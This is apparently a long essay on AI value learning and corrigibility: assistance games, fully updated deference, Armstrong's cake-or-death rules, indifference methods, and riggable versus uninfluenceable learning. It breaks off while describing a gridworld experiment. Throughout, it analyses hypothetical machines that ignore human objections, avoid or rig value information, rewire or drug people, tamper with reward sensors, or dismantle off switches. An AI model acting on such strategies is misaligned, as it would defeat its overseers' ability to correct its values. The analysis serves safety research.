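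A machine that uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning might conclude from Miriam's behavior that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. It would then have no reason to infer that she wants to avoid the flu. A machine with the network could predict that she would also value a mask, even if she had never worn one, and that its value to her would be 10 points if she believed it would lower her risk to 0.2. It could also predict that she would stop wanting the vaccine if she learned it didn't work. It could likewise infer that people want to avoid a catastrophe that has never happened, because the catastrophe would destroy things they are known to value.

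The network still requires assumptions about people's beliefs and mistakes. If Miriam had the injection because her employer required it, a machine that attributed it to fear of the flu would also make wrong predictions about masks, because the method extends the machine's earlier inferences, including any errors. De Font-Reaulx leaves open which values the machine should serve when someone's values depend on false beliefs, as the smoker's do.

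### Why a well-informed machine stops deferring

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains assistance games with a babysitting robot whose goal is to maximize the mother's utility function, which it doesn't know at first. The robot is about to take the children to the park when she barricades the door and shouts at it not to. Her behavior is evidence that she doesn't want the trip, so the robot stays home. According to the article, Stuart Russell and CHAI, the research center he founded, hope this approach could also work for superintelligent machines.

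The robot stops because her objection is evidence about what she wants. Suppose the trip is worth 10 if she wants it and −30 if she doesn't, and staying at home is worth 0. She always objects if she doesn't want the trip, but she also objects 5% of the time when she does want it, because she has misunderstood where the robot is going.

| Robot's credence that she wants the trip | Expected value of going whatever she says | Expected value of going unless she objects |
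|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 7.6 |
| 0.95 | 8 | 9.0 |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 9.4 |

Once the robot's credence is above about 0.984, it expects to do better for her by ignoring her objections. If she never objected by mistake, ignoring her would never be better, but the benefit of listening would still fall to zero as the robot's credence approached 1. Writers on AI safety call this the problem of fully updated deference. The robot defers to people only to the extent that they can tell it something new about what they want.

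If the robot is right about the mother, it serves her well by going, but it may be confident and wrong. Suppose every utility function it considers depends only on how much fun the children have and how much rest their mother gets. She objects because a dog at the park has been biting people. None of those functions gives any weight to safety, so the robot will attribute her objection to a misunderstanding. More evidence will make it more confident in whichever of the wrong functions best predicts her behavior.

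Arbital uses the term "ideal target" for the utility function that an agent would have after updating on all possible evidence. If a meta-utility function makes chocolate worth €8 in worlds where the sky is blue and €5 in worlds where it isn't, the ideal target makes it worth €8. A designer who had meant to tie the value of chocolate to whether people enjoy it couldn't correct the mistake by showing the agent more evidence. Even the designer's protests wouldn't be evidence about the color of the sky.

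The machine's uncertainty therefore gives its designers time to find their mistakes, but only while it still has something to learn from the designers. They can't extend that time by giving it a doubt it can never resolve, because, as with the coin in the sealed box, it would act on a fixed average and have no reason to ask anyone.

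## Rules that limit how a distribution over values may shift

In an assistance game, the machine is uncertain about a parameter θ, which describes what a person wants and which no action can change. Designers may be unable to specify such a fact and may have only a procedure, such as letting the machine ask its programmers and adopt whatever values they name. Another approach restricts how the machine's probability that each utility function is correct may shift, without defining what makes a utility function correct.

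Armstrong developed this approach in the 2015 paper that contains the decision rule with C(u). A machine that learns values while it works already has some values, and it could use them to influence what it learns. Armstrong calls this motivated value selection. The machine might question particular people, wait until they are tired, or choose its examples to suit its values. People tend to react differently to diverting a trolley and to pushing a man in front of it, so a machine that generalizes from a few cases could ask about whichever one leads to the values it prefers.

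### Cake or death

In one of Armstrong's examples, which are named after an Eddie Izzard sketch, a machine can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It has a credence of 0.5 that the correct utility function counts cakes and 0.5 that it counts deaths. Before acting, it can ask its programmer which function is correct, and the answer will settle the question for it. If it doesn't ask, a cake is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and three deaths are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it will cause the deaths.

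Whether it asks depends on which credences it uses to score what it will do after hearing the answer.

| | What the machine then does | Score by its present credences | Score by its later credences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks and hears "cake" | One cake | 0.5 | 1 |
| Asks and hears "death" | Three deaths | 1.5 | 3 |
| Average if it asks | | 1 | 2 |
| Doesn't ask | Three deaths | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A machine that uses its present credences scores asking at 1 and not asking at 1.5, so it doesn't ask. Armstrong calls this the naive version of the problem, which arises when a designer replaces P(C(u) | w), the probability that u is correct in world w, with P(C(u) | e, a), the probability that u is correct given the evidence so far and the action. The second probability is 0.5 whatever the programmer says, so the machine treats its future self as having the wrong values. Armstrong warns that the error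 is obvious in this example but easy to make without noticing. The original decision rule avoids the error because it scores asking at 2.

In the sophisticated version, the machine has worked out that the programmer will say "cake". If it asks, it will value only cake and bake one, for a score of 1. If it doesn't ask, its credences will stay at 0.5 and it will cause three deaths, for a score of 1.5. So it still doesn't ask, and this time the original decision rule gives the same result. If the machine could make three cakes or one death instead, asking would score 3 and not asking would score 1.5. It would give up almost 1.5 points to hear the word "cake", and might scheme to get someone to say it.

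### From expected evidence to expected ethics

A machine with ordinary beliefs about an ordinary fact could not behave like this. Suppose that an agent has a credence in a hypothesis h and is about to make an observation, which will be either o or not-o. Its expected credence afterwards is

P(o) × P(h | o) + P(¬o) × P(h | ¬o)

The first product is the probability that h and o are both true, and the second is the probability that h is true and o is not. These are the only two ways h can be true, so the products add up to the agent's present credence in h. An agent who conditionalizes therefore has an expected future credence equal to its present one, a result called conservation of expected evidence. Jill's laboratory test, for example, was equally likely to raise her credence in drug B from 0.5 to 0.8 or to lower it to 0.2, so her expected credence was 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Nesov,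 Ruby and colleagues explain in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* that a small chance of strong evidence one way has to balance a large chance of weak evidence the other way. If another test had a 10% chance of raising Jill's credence from 0.5 to 0.95, it would need a 90% chance of lowering it to 0.45.

Armstrong requires the same of credences about values. For every utility function u and every action a,

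E[P(C(u) | a)] = P(C(u))

He calls this conservation of expected ethics. The machine can still learn: if it considers both answers equally likely, asking can move its credence in cake from 0.5 to 0 or 1. But if it knows that the programmer would say "cake", its expected credence after asking is 1, so its credence must already be 1. It will then bake the cake whether or not it asks, so it gains nothing by staying silent.

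A machine that already conditionalizes can still break this rule. *Conservation of expected moral evidence clarified* illustrates this with a child who wants a cookie. She suspects that any parent would say that stealing cookies is wrong, so she steals one without asking. She values leaving the cookie at 0, stealing it without having asked at 1, and stealing it after a parent has said no at −1. These values are consistent, and she can be a perfect Bayesian, because conservation of expected evidence covers only things that don't depend on the agent's decisions. For example, nobody can expect to change their estimate of how many pulsars the galaxy contained last year, but someone with enough power could change their estimate for next year by building some. The child has made the wrongness of stealing depend on whether she asks, which the moral rule forbids.

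Commenters found the example unconvincing. One suggested that the child is only avoiding the heavier penalty for open disobedience. Another pointed out that under parental or legal authority, ignoring a direct order is a further wrong, so stealing after a refusal is worse. The rule therefore assumes that asking whether an act is wrong can't affect whether it is, and some moral systems reject that assumption.

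### When the moral option is the hard one

The rule also fails to cover statements that combine facts and values. In another of Armstrong's cases, either cake or death is easier to make. The machine can make three of the easier one or one of the other, and it will learn which is easier before it acts. Its expected score is 1.5, because it will make three of the easier one and has a credence of 0.5 that this is the right thing to make.

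Now a reliable source says that the moral option is the hard one. The table shows how the machine's credences change.

| | Cake is easy | Death is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Cake is right | 1/4, then 0 | 1/4, then 1/2 |
| Death is right | 1/4, then 1/2 | 1/4, then 0 |

Once the machine learns which option is hard, it will make one of that option and score 1. So if it expects to hear that the moral option is the hard one, it has a motive to avoid the source. If it expected to hear that the moral option is the easy one, its score would rise to 3, and it would try very hard to hear it. Yet neither statement breaks the rule, because the machine's credence that cake is right is 1/2 before and after. The first statement does lower its credence that cake is right given that cake is easy, from 1/2 to 0. Lewis's argument against Desire as Belief also relied on a lesson that combines value and fact.

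Armstrong therefore strengthens the rule to hold conditionally on any fact h:

E[P(C(u) | h, a)] = P(C(u) | h)

Let h be "death is easy". If the machine listens to the source, its credence that death is right given h will be 0. The stronger rule requires this credence to be 0 already, whether or not the machine listens. The machine therefore expects to make the hard thing either way, and its expected score is 1. The basic rule is the special case in which h is a tautology.

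A machine that follows both the original decision rule and the stronger rule has no reason to avoid free information of any kind. It seeks information about values only to make better decisions. Armstrong thinks designers might want a young machine to seek out its values more actively. But a bonus for learning would give the machine new things to avoid. For example, a machine that had heard several people praise cake might stay away from someone likely to disagree.

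### What the rules forbid and what they allow

Armstrong did not know how to build a machine that satisfies the stronger rule. He considered starting with rough probabilities and adjusting them until the equations hold, but he was unsure whether this would work in general or whether extreme values would distort it. He also thought the rule might be too strong to be useful, and that designers might have to limit which facts h it covers.

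Let h be "the customer says 'home'". Given h, the sandwich drone's credence that she wants home delivery is 0.9 if it let her answer freely and 0.5 if it threatened her. The stronger rule requires both credences to equal the same number, P(C(u) | h), so the drone could not treat her answer as uninformative after a threat. The rule is plausible only for facts that the machine's actions don't affect, such as which address is closer.

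The basic rule has the opposite defect. Armstrong (2016), in *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough*, imagines a machine that considers two utility functions equally likely and updates on how people answer questions. He lists five things it could do without breaking the rule:

- not ask
- ask casually
- ask emphatically
- build a robot that randomly rewires people to give one answer or the other
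- build a robot that works out which answer people are going to give and rewires them to give the opposite one.

In the original cake-or-death case, random rewiring scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, the same as asking. If people were slow to answer, the machine would score higher by rewiring them. The rule stops the machine from favoring one answer, but it doesn't make the score depend on whether the answer comes from the people or from a coin.

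The reversing robot satisfies the rule only because the machine's credence is evenly split. If its credence in cake were 0.7, reversing people's answers would give an expected credence of 0.3 and break the rule. Random rewiring would still satisfy the rule if the robot chose "cake" 70% of the time. The stronger rule excludes both robots if h can be "left alone, people would say 'cake'". Given that fact, asking leads to a credence of 1 in cake, random rewiring to an expected credence of 0.5 and reversal to 0, so a machine that accepted all three answers at face value would violate the rule. But the designers would then have to define what people would say if left alone, which is much of what they had hoped to avoid.

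### Desires that a person can expect to change

Philosophers have discussed a similar rule for people. In 1984, Bas van Fraassen proposed that a rational person's credence in a claim should equal the credence she expects to have later. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory*, extends this to desires. By his principle of Desire Reflection, how much a person wants X now should equal how much she expects to want it later:

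Des₁(X) = E₁[Des₂(X)]

People can still change their tastes. Someone may prefer bananas to oranges today and know that she will prefer oranges tomorrow. But she shouldn't want a banana for tomorrow's lunch if she knows that tomorrow morning she will want an orange for that lunch.

Someone who violates the principle risks losing money. Suppose you get orange juice every morning from a stand outside your door. Today you would pay 10 cents to have coffee instead the day after tomorrow, but you know that tomorrow you will pay 10 cents to switch back. If you make both trades, you pay 20 cents for the juice you would have had anyway. You could anticipate this and refuse the first trade, but Arntzenius still finds such foreseeable reversals worrying.

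His own argument needs only Weak Desire Reflection, which forbids reversals that come merely from conditionalizing on evidence. Suppose a friend who shares your values and initial credences learns something she isn't allowed to tell you, but she can advise you on what to do. You should surely take her advice. Your future self is in the same position as this friend if she differs from you only in having more information.

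In a comment on Armstrong's 2016 post, Ryan Carey noted that conservation of expected ethics is roughly Weak Desire Reflection. The comparison seems to fit Armstrong's stronger rule better. When the source says that the moral option is the hard one, the machine's credence in each utility function stays the same, but the value it puts on "make three of whichever is easy" falls from 1.5 to 0. Desire Reflection applies to that option too, so a machine that expected this fall would violate Desire Reflection but obey the basic rule.

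Arntzenius uses Weak Desire Reflection to criticize evidential decision theory. In his version of Newcomb's problem, box B contains $1, and box A contains $10 only if a predictor who is right 90% of the time predicted that Mary would take A alone. Under evidential decision theory, taking A alone is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and taking both is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2. Suppose Mary types in her choice and then sees what is in the boxes, but doesn't fully trust her memory of what she typed. If A is empty, having chosen both is worth 1 and having chosen A alone is worth 0. If A contains $10, the values are 11 and 10. Before she looks, Mary prefers A alone, but she knows that whatever she sees will make her prefer to have chosen both.

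Causal decision theory avoids this reversal because it assigns a higher value to taking both boxes in each of the two situations Mary might be in, and new evidence can change only how probable she thinks each situation is. The credence she expects to have in each situation after seeing the evidence equals her present credence. Evidential decision theory uses credences conditional on her act, and the expected value of a conditional credence can differ from its present value.

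Wolfgang Schwarz has sketched a proof that reflection for beliefs implies reflection for desires. The sketch starts from a person who knows exactly how strong her later desire will be. Mary doesn't know this, since she may end up valuing the boxes both at 1 or both at 11.

Armstrong's stronger rule also depends on how conditional credences behave, because it is about credences given h. Sophie had a credence of 0.67 that all suffering counts, given that chickens can suffer, and a credence of 0.4 that eating chicken is wrong. If she learns whether eating chicken is wrong, the first credence will become 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. Weighting these by her present credences in the two answers gives 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4, not 0.67. To get 0.67, we have to weight the answers by how probable they are given that chickens can suffer. Even an ideal Bayesian will break Armstrong's rule unless we calculate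 its expectation that way.

### Restricting actions instead of updates

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to a machine that learns from a reward signal. Such a machine may tamper with its sensors so that they always report the maximum reward, which researchers call wireheading. Everitt and Hutter treat each reward as evidence about the true utility function and restrict the machine's actions by comparing two of its probability distributions.

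The first, B(r | s), is the probability that the machine will observe reward r in state s. The second is a distribution over utility functions, which we can write D(u) to distinguish it from the correctness event. It implies a probability D(r | s) that state s is really worth r. With honest sensors, the two should agree. The machine may take an action only if, in every state the action might lead to and for every reward r,

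B(r | s) = D(r | s)

In one of their examples, a chess-playing machine can reach a neutral position or lose the game. It has a credence of 2/3 in the true utility function, which assigns 0 to the neutral position and −1 to losing, and 1/3 in a function that assigns 0 to the neutral position and +1 to losing. It can also tamper with its sensor so that the sensor reports a reward of 1. If it loses and the sensor reports 1, only the second function fits the evidence, so the machine becomes certain that losing is good and assigns a value of 1 to the plan of losing and tampering. Without the restriction, it chooses that plan.

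The restriction rules this out. The machine is certain that the altered sensor will report 1, but it assigns a probability of only 1/3 to losing being worth 1. With an accurate sensor, losing has an expected value of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the machine prefers the neutral position, which is worth 0.

Everitt and Hutter prove that every permitted action conserves expected ethics. By Bayes's rule, the machine's expected credence in u after seeing the reward is

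Σ B(r | s) × D(u) × D(r | s, u) / D(r | s)

where the sum runs over the possible rewards. Since B(r | s) and D(r | s) are equal, they cancel. The values of D(r | s, u) add up to 1, which leaves D(u). The machine can still learn from the reward it actually receives, just as deciding to look in the fridge tells you nothing about whether there is milk, but looking does.

A practical advantage is that designers only need to query the machine's probabilities. They don't have to list every way of tampering with a sensor or inspect the machine's internal representation for signs of tampering. Everitt and Hutter tested the design in a toy model with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor settings. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent always chose the setting that reported the maximum reward of 3. Under most parameter settings, the restricted agent could choose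 only states with accurate sensors.

The restriction still allows some tampering. In the neutral position, where both utility functions give 0, a sensor stuck at zero gives the same reading as a working one. If the two functions were equally likely, the restriction would also let the machine lose with a sensor that swapped +1 and −1, which is the chess version of Armstrong's reversing robot. Everitt and Hutter reply that the machine has no incentive to do such things and that tampering usually takes deliberate effort. Their proof also covers only a single action followed by a single reward. It requires the two distributions to agree whenever the sensors work correctly, and how to guarantee this is still an open question.

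### Paying a machine to accept new values

Armstrong's alternative gives the machine one utility function at a time, without assigning probabilities to which function is correct. Each time the programmers replace the function, they compensate the machine for the change. *Proper value learning through indifference* introduces the idea with a donor who gives £10 a day to a malaria charity and thinks a pound to Oxfam does a tenth as much good. If someone else gives £9 to the malaria charity on the donor's behalf, the donor can switch to Oxfam without losing anything, since £10 to Oxfam is worth £1 to the malaria charity. With a machine, designers can provide the compensation directly in utility.

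Suppose that the machine maximizes u and receives a signal to switch to v. Its overall utility changes from u + K to

v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u) + K

Here K is the sum of past compensatory rewards, u→v means that the switch happens and u→u means that it fails. When the switch happens, the machine loses what it expects to achieve by its new values and gains what it would have expected to achieve by the old ones. If it counts deaths and expects to cause three, and would expect to make one cake after switching to counting cakes, the switch leaves it with an expected 1 − 1 + 3 = 3, the same as before. It therefore has no reason to seek the signal or to block it. Armstrong sends the signal through a random process with a tiny chance of blocking it permanently, which gives the failed switch a definite meaning.

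An earlier version of the formula subtracted the expected value of the old function, u, after the switch instead of the expected value of the new function, v. Armstrong noticed that this fails if v is u − 10. The machine would behave as before, so it would receive no compensation, but its score would drop by 10, so it would resist the change.

Armstrong proves that with the corrected formula the machine acts as a pure u-maximizer before the switch and a pure v-maximizer after it. As a result, a machine that values cake and can bake one now or three tomorrow will wait, even if it will switch to other values tonight. It waits because its compensation for the switch depends on what it would have achieved if its values had stayed the same. By tomorrow it will no longer want to bake, so it will never make any cake. The machine would also sacrifice anything it is going to value later for a tiny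 gain by its present values. Armstrong accepts these drawbacks in exchange for indifference.

The machine also has no motive to protect the mechanism that changes its values. He points out that a machine indifferent to its off switch might take the switch apart for raw materials, and other researchers have noted that it could build subordinate machines without the mechanism. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) finds a related weakness in a simple form of indifference. The reward for shutting down equals only what the machine expects once it has reached the off switch, so it may still have a reason to avoid reaching the switch. The paper suggests setting the reward to what the machine would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether.

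Commenters on *Proper value learning through indifference* objected that the machine would not resist a saboteur who changed its values, and that it has values forced on it more than it learns them. Armstrong answered that it would resist any change that didn't come through the approved process. He acknowledges that this process still has to be a good one, because the formula doesn't specify when values should change or to what.

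*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot with a different motive to interfere. The robot is supposed to give wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later serve drinks. It gets 1 point for serving someone who has a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone who doesn't. It also loses 1 point for asking to see ID. Humans check for mistakes 1% of the time, and it loses 1 point if they find one. Half of the customers are adults, and two thirds look their true age group. Giving a wristband to someone who looks too young has an expected score of about 0.99, while refusing one has an expected score of 0, so the robot gives everyone a wristband.

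One remedy is to make the reward for drinks depend on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked ID. The answer depends only on the customer's age, so it is unriggable, meaning its probability doesn't depend on what the robot does. The robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. But the designers have to specify the default policy, which here is always checking ID, and have an accurate model of the world. Human staff also lose some control, because taking away a customer's real wristband no longer changes the robot's reward for serving that customer.

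### When moral and factual learning conflict

All these designs are meant to give a machine no motive to avoid learning about values. It is less clear that a rational person should always want such information. Jeffrey Sanford Russell (2021), in *The Value of Normative Information*, gives an example in which several standard theories imply that a person should not seek it.

Rita can keep a sticker, worth 32 to her, or stake it on a fair coin toss for a mug worth 96. She knows that one of two decision theories is correct and gives each a credence of one half. The first is expected utility theory, and the second allows for aversion to risk. The second theory starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well, so the gamble is worth (1/2)² × 96 = 24. An oracle offers to tell her for free which theory is correct.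 If she asks, she will gamble when expected utility theory is correct and keep the sticker when it isn't.

| | Expected utility | Risk-averse theory | Average | Average, judging each theory only where it is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 48 | 24 | 36 | 36 |
| Keep the sticker | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Ask the oracle | 40 | 22 | 31 | 40 |

Both theories rank asking below gambling, and averaging them puts it last. Alice's decision about the bed nets differed because averaging made the answer worth up to 3 points to her. Russell concludes that the expected-choiceworthiness argument for moral information doesn't hold in general.

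The cause resembles the naive cake-or-death error. The oracle scores low under expected utility theory because Rita might learn that the other theory is correct and act on it, which is a mistake by the standards of expected utility theory. Russell asks why a theory's verdict should matter in cases where the theory is false. The last column scores each case only by the theory that is correct in it, so asking scores 0.5 × 48 + 0.5 × 32 = 40, the highest score. Armstrong's decision rule likewise scores each world by the utility functions that are correct there.

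Russell proves that anyone who always values moral information must combine the theories in roughly this way, giving each at least enough weight to break ties. This rules out following only one's favorite theory, as well as Weatherson's view that people should do what is in fact good. But this requirement conflicts with valuing ordinary information. Rico, who is unsure about the same two theories, can take 23 points for certain or accept a gamble on two coin tosses.

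| What the gamble pays | Both coins land heads | Only the first lands heads | The first lands tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| If expected utility theory is correct | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| If the risk-averse theory is correct | 96 | 0 | 32 |

If expected utility theory is correct, the gamble and the certain payment are equally good. If the risk-averse theory is correct, the gamble is worth (3/4)² × 32 + (1/4)² × 64 = 22, so Rico should take the certain 23. Now suppose he can see the first coin before choosing. Under the risk-averse theory, the gamble is then worth (1/2)² × 96 = 24 if the coin lands heads and 32 if it lands tails. Both exceed 23, so he knows in advance that he would gamble either way. Since looking would lead him to accept the gamble, which he now considers the worse option, he should refuse to look.

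Russell doesn't know whether to give up the value of moral information, to let it take precedence over factual information, or to accept that avoiding information is sometimes rational. The conflict arises only if some theory that Rico takes seriously is averse to risk in this way. If all his theories maximized expected utility and differed only in what they valued, he could welcome both kinds of information. Armstrong's machine is in that position, because it is uncertain about which utility function is correct, not about how to choose under risk. The conflict would return if its designers also gave it some credence in a risk-averse decision theory.

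## Where the factual model and the rules agree, and where they part

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies a machine that is still learning its reward function while it acts to earn reward. Two ways to keep such a machine from steering what it learns are to make preferences a fact it can't change and to restrict how its probabilities may move. The paper defines a version of each idea in one mathematical framework, so we can work out when the two coincide.

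### Two conditions on learning

The framework has six parts:

- a history, h, is the complete record of the machine's actions and observations
- a reward function, R, gives each history a score
- a policy, π, is the machine's way of choosing actions
- an environment, μ, determines how probable each observation is after each action
- a prior, ξ, is the machine's initial probability distribution over environments
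- a learning process, ρ, gives each reward function a probability once the history is complete, written P(R | h, ρ).

Any way of turning histories into probabilities counts as a learning process here, even one in which the machine writes down its own reward function.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the correct reward function depends only on facts about the environment. There must be a distribution, η, that gives each reward function a probability in each environment. The machine's probabilities must then follow from η and from ordinary updating about which environment it is in:

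P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ)

A learning process is unriggable if the machine's actions make no difference to the reward function it can expect to end up with. A reward function is just a list of scores, one for each history, so we can average several of them. After history h, the average weighted by probability is

e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) × R

The process is unriggable if the expected value of this average,

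Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) × e(h)

is the same for every policy π. This must hold from every point in the interaction, not only from the start. The condition is slightly weaker than conservation of expected ethics, which protects the probability of each function separately. If a machine could exchange an even chance of R₁ and R₂ for certainty in ½R₁ + ½R₂, it would break Armstrong's earlier rule but not this one.

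The post *learning and manipulating learning*, which introduces the paper, calls unriggability a syntactic condition and uninfluenceability a semantic one. Its example is a coin that someone has tossed and left on a rock. A machine can visit the coin once, and afterwards it is certain that the coin will keep showing the side it last saw. The machine would be just as certain if it had turned the coin over itself, so its certainty doesn't show that it has learned anything. Unriggability distinguishes the two cases by the expected probability of heads, which stays at 0.5 if the machine looks at the coin but rises to 1 if it sets the coin to heads.

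### A child asks a parent for career advice

In the paper's main example, a child is choosing between banking and medicine and asks one parent. The child adopts the reward function R_B if the parent says "banker" and R_D if the parent says "doctor". Banking is the easier way to earn reward, so a child with R_B will get 10 and a child with R_D will get 1. The same learning process can meet the two conditions or fail them, depending on what the child believes about the parents.

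| What the child believes | Expected function after asking the mother | Expected function after asking the father | Unriggable | Uninfluenceable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | ½R_B + ½R_D | ½R_B + ½R_D | Yes | Yes |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | ½R_B + ½R_D | ½R_B + ½R_D | Yes | No |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | R_B | R_D | No | No |

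If the parents agree, there are two possible worlds. R_B is correct in one and R_D in the other, and the child can find out which world is actual by asking either parent.

If the answers are independent, there are four possible worlds, including one in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". Suppose the process is uninfluenceable, so that η assigns R_B a probability in that world. After the mother says "banker", the child is certain of R_B but still thinks the father might have said "doctor". R_B must therefore have probability 1 in every world where the mother would say "banker", including this one. By the same reasoning about a father who says "doctor", R_D must also have probability 1 in this world. R_B and R_D can't both have probability 1, so no such η exists. In this world, the choice of parent determines the reward function, although the child can't exploit this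 without knowing how the parents would answer.

In the table's last case, the child knows which career each parent will name, and so can choose a career by choosing whom to ask. Since banking gives more reward, the child asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues then add a penalty of 1 point for asking her. The child still asks her and gets 10 − 1 = 9, instead of 1 from asking the father. Yet both reward functions favor asking the father, since R_B would give 10 instead of 9 and R_D would give 1 instead of 0. The child gives up a point under either reward function in order to be scored by the one that gives higher rewards.

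Armstrong and colleagues prove that a machine that maximizes expected reward under an unriggable process never makes a sacrifice of this kind. They also prove that for any riggable process, some relabeling of the reward functions leads the machine to make one, without changing the structure of the process.

A riggable process can look reasonable. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes a machine that has to learn whether people prefer cake or death and can consult two guards, one truthful and one a liar. Once it is 99% sure which guard is truthful, it accepts that guard's answer. Suppose it is 98% sure the red guard is truthful, expects him to say "cake", and could produce death much more easily. A little more evidence would commit it to cake, so it has a reason to stop investigating. If it were powerful enough, it could instead take control of the guard and make him say "death" before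 becoming any surer.

### Why the factual model obeys the rule

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The proof is short:

1. Under policy π, the expected final probability of R is Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) × P(R | h, ρ).
2. Since the process is uninfluenceable, this equals Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ).
3. Changing the order of addition gives Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) × P(μ | h, ξ).
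4. The inner sum is the probability that the machine expects to give environment μ once it has seen the history. By conservation of expected evidence, that is the probability it gives μ now, P(μ | ξ).
5. The result is Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | ξ), which doesn't contain π.

If the expected probability of each reward function is the same under every policy, so is the expected average of the functions. The proof gives the stronger result that the process conserves expected ethics. A designer who makes values depend on fixed facts therefore does not need to add Armstrong's basic rule separately, as long as the machine conditionalizes.

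Step 4 assumes that the machine's choice of policy gives it no evidence about its environment. Weatherson's Hero would violate this assumption, because her choosing an A-type action was evidence that the action was good.

### What the converse requires

The example of the child with independent parents shows that an unriggable process can be influenceable, but Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. If we can enlarge the set of environments and choose new reward functions, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one that gives the same expected reward function after every history. The two processes lead to the same best behavior.

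For the child, four environments are enough, but the reward functions in them are strange. In the table below, R_B gives 10 points for becoming a banker, R_D gives 1 point for becoming a doctor, and neither gives any points for the other career.

| What the mother and father would say | "True" reward function | Value of banking | Value of medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banker, banker | 3/2·R_B − 1/2·R_D | 15 | −0.5 |
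| Banker, doctor | 1/2·R_B + 1/2·R_D | 5 | 0.5 |
| Doctor, banker | 1/2·R_B + 1/2·R_D | 5 | 0.5 |
| Doctor, doctor | 3/2·R_D − 1/2·R_B | −5 | 1.5 |

If the mother says "banker", the top two rows are equally likely. Banking is then worth (15 + 5)/2 = 10 on average and medicine (−0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0, exactly as under R_B. The same holds for the other three answers.

The arithmetic is correct, but these functions exist only to produce the right averages, and it is hard to believe that they describe what the child should value. When both parents recommend banking, the "true" function makes medicine worse than nothing, which neither parent said. It can't express uncertainty between their recommendations either, because it gives one of R_B and R_D a negative weight, which no weighted average does.

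The account becomes stranger if the child can also ask the other parent. Under the original process, the first answer is final. In the table, a child who heard "banker" twice would learn that the top row is the actual one and would have to start treating medicine as harmful. The proof's construction prevents this by treating what the father would say if asked first and what he would say if asked after the mother as separate facts. The child can then hear his answer after the mother's without learning anything about what he would have said first.

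The theorem shows that we can always invent facts that would produce the same behavior as the rule, not that anyone who follows the rule has been learning about facts all along. People who think there is a truth about which career is better for the child have no reason to accept the invented facts, and those who think there is no such truth don't need them.

### The chess player that tries to lose

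The paper's chess example most clearly illustrates what unriggability permits. A coin toss decides which side a machine will play. On heads, the machine plays white and gets 1 point if white wins; on tails, it plays black and gets 1 point if black wins. Before the toss, the machine may swap the reward functions but not the sides, so that after heads it would play white and get 1 point if black won.

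The process is unriggable because the machine has a probability of 1/2 of ending up with the function that rewards a white win, whether or not it reverses the assignment. But losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning. Suppose the machine can win half its games when it tries to win and lose 95% when it tries to lose. It expects 0.5 points if it leaves the assignment alone and 0.95 if it reverses it, so it reverses the assignment and plays to lose.

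Armstrong found the same weakness with the robot that rewires people to give the opposite answer. The rule stops the machine from changing the average of the reward functions, but the machine can still gain by changing which function goes with which situation. It could not do so if the coin revealed a fact about which reward function is correct, because the correct function in a world where the coin lands heads would then be the same whatever the machine did.

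The converse theorem applies here too, and it shows that an uninfluenceable learning process guarantees little unless the facts are chosen sensibly. To build the equivalent factual account, we have to treat the coin toss after a reversal and the toss without one as independent. If the two tosses would land on different sides, the "true" function gives one color a weight of 3/2 and the other −1/2. If they would land on the same side, each color has a weight of 1/2 and it doesn't matter who wins. A machine with these beliefs has an uninfluenceable learning process but still reverses the assignment and tries to lose.

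A commenter on *learning and manipulating learning* raised a related objection. Suppose the machine is certain from the start that its reward function counts how often its human teacher smiles. Nothing it does can change that function, so the process meets both conditions, but the machine has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that makes people smile. The conditions stop a machine from manipulating people to change its goal, but not from manipulating them to achieve it. The commenter concluded that designers would need further constraints that separate the teacher's mind from the rest of the environment.

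### Learning from what someone would have said

Armstrong and colleagues use a general form of the wristband robot's remedy, which relied on what would have happened under a default policy, to make any learning process uninfluenceable. If we tell a machine to maximize the reward function that someone will write on a piece of paper an hour from now, it can write the function itself, so the process is riggable. If we instead tell it to maximize the function that someone would have written had we never turned the machine on, it gains nothing by writing on the paper, because its own message isn't evidence of what that person would have written.

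The general method is to choose a default policy, π, and ask what the original process would have concluded if the machine had followed it. In each environment, the probability of a reward function is

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h, ρ)

Here π is a policy the designers fixed in advance, so the result depends only on the environment and not on what the machine actually does.

The experiment testing this uses a 4 × 3 grid based on the parent example. The agent starts with the father one square to its west and the mother two squares to its east. Money, worth 10 under R_B, lies one square to the north, and a stethoscope, worth 1 under R_D, lies one square to the south. Each move reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. The agent learns its reward function from whichever parent it visits first, and if it visits neither, it gives each function a probability of 1/2.

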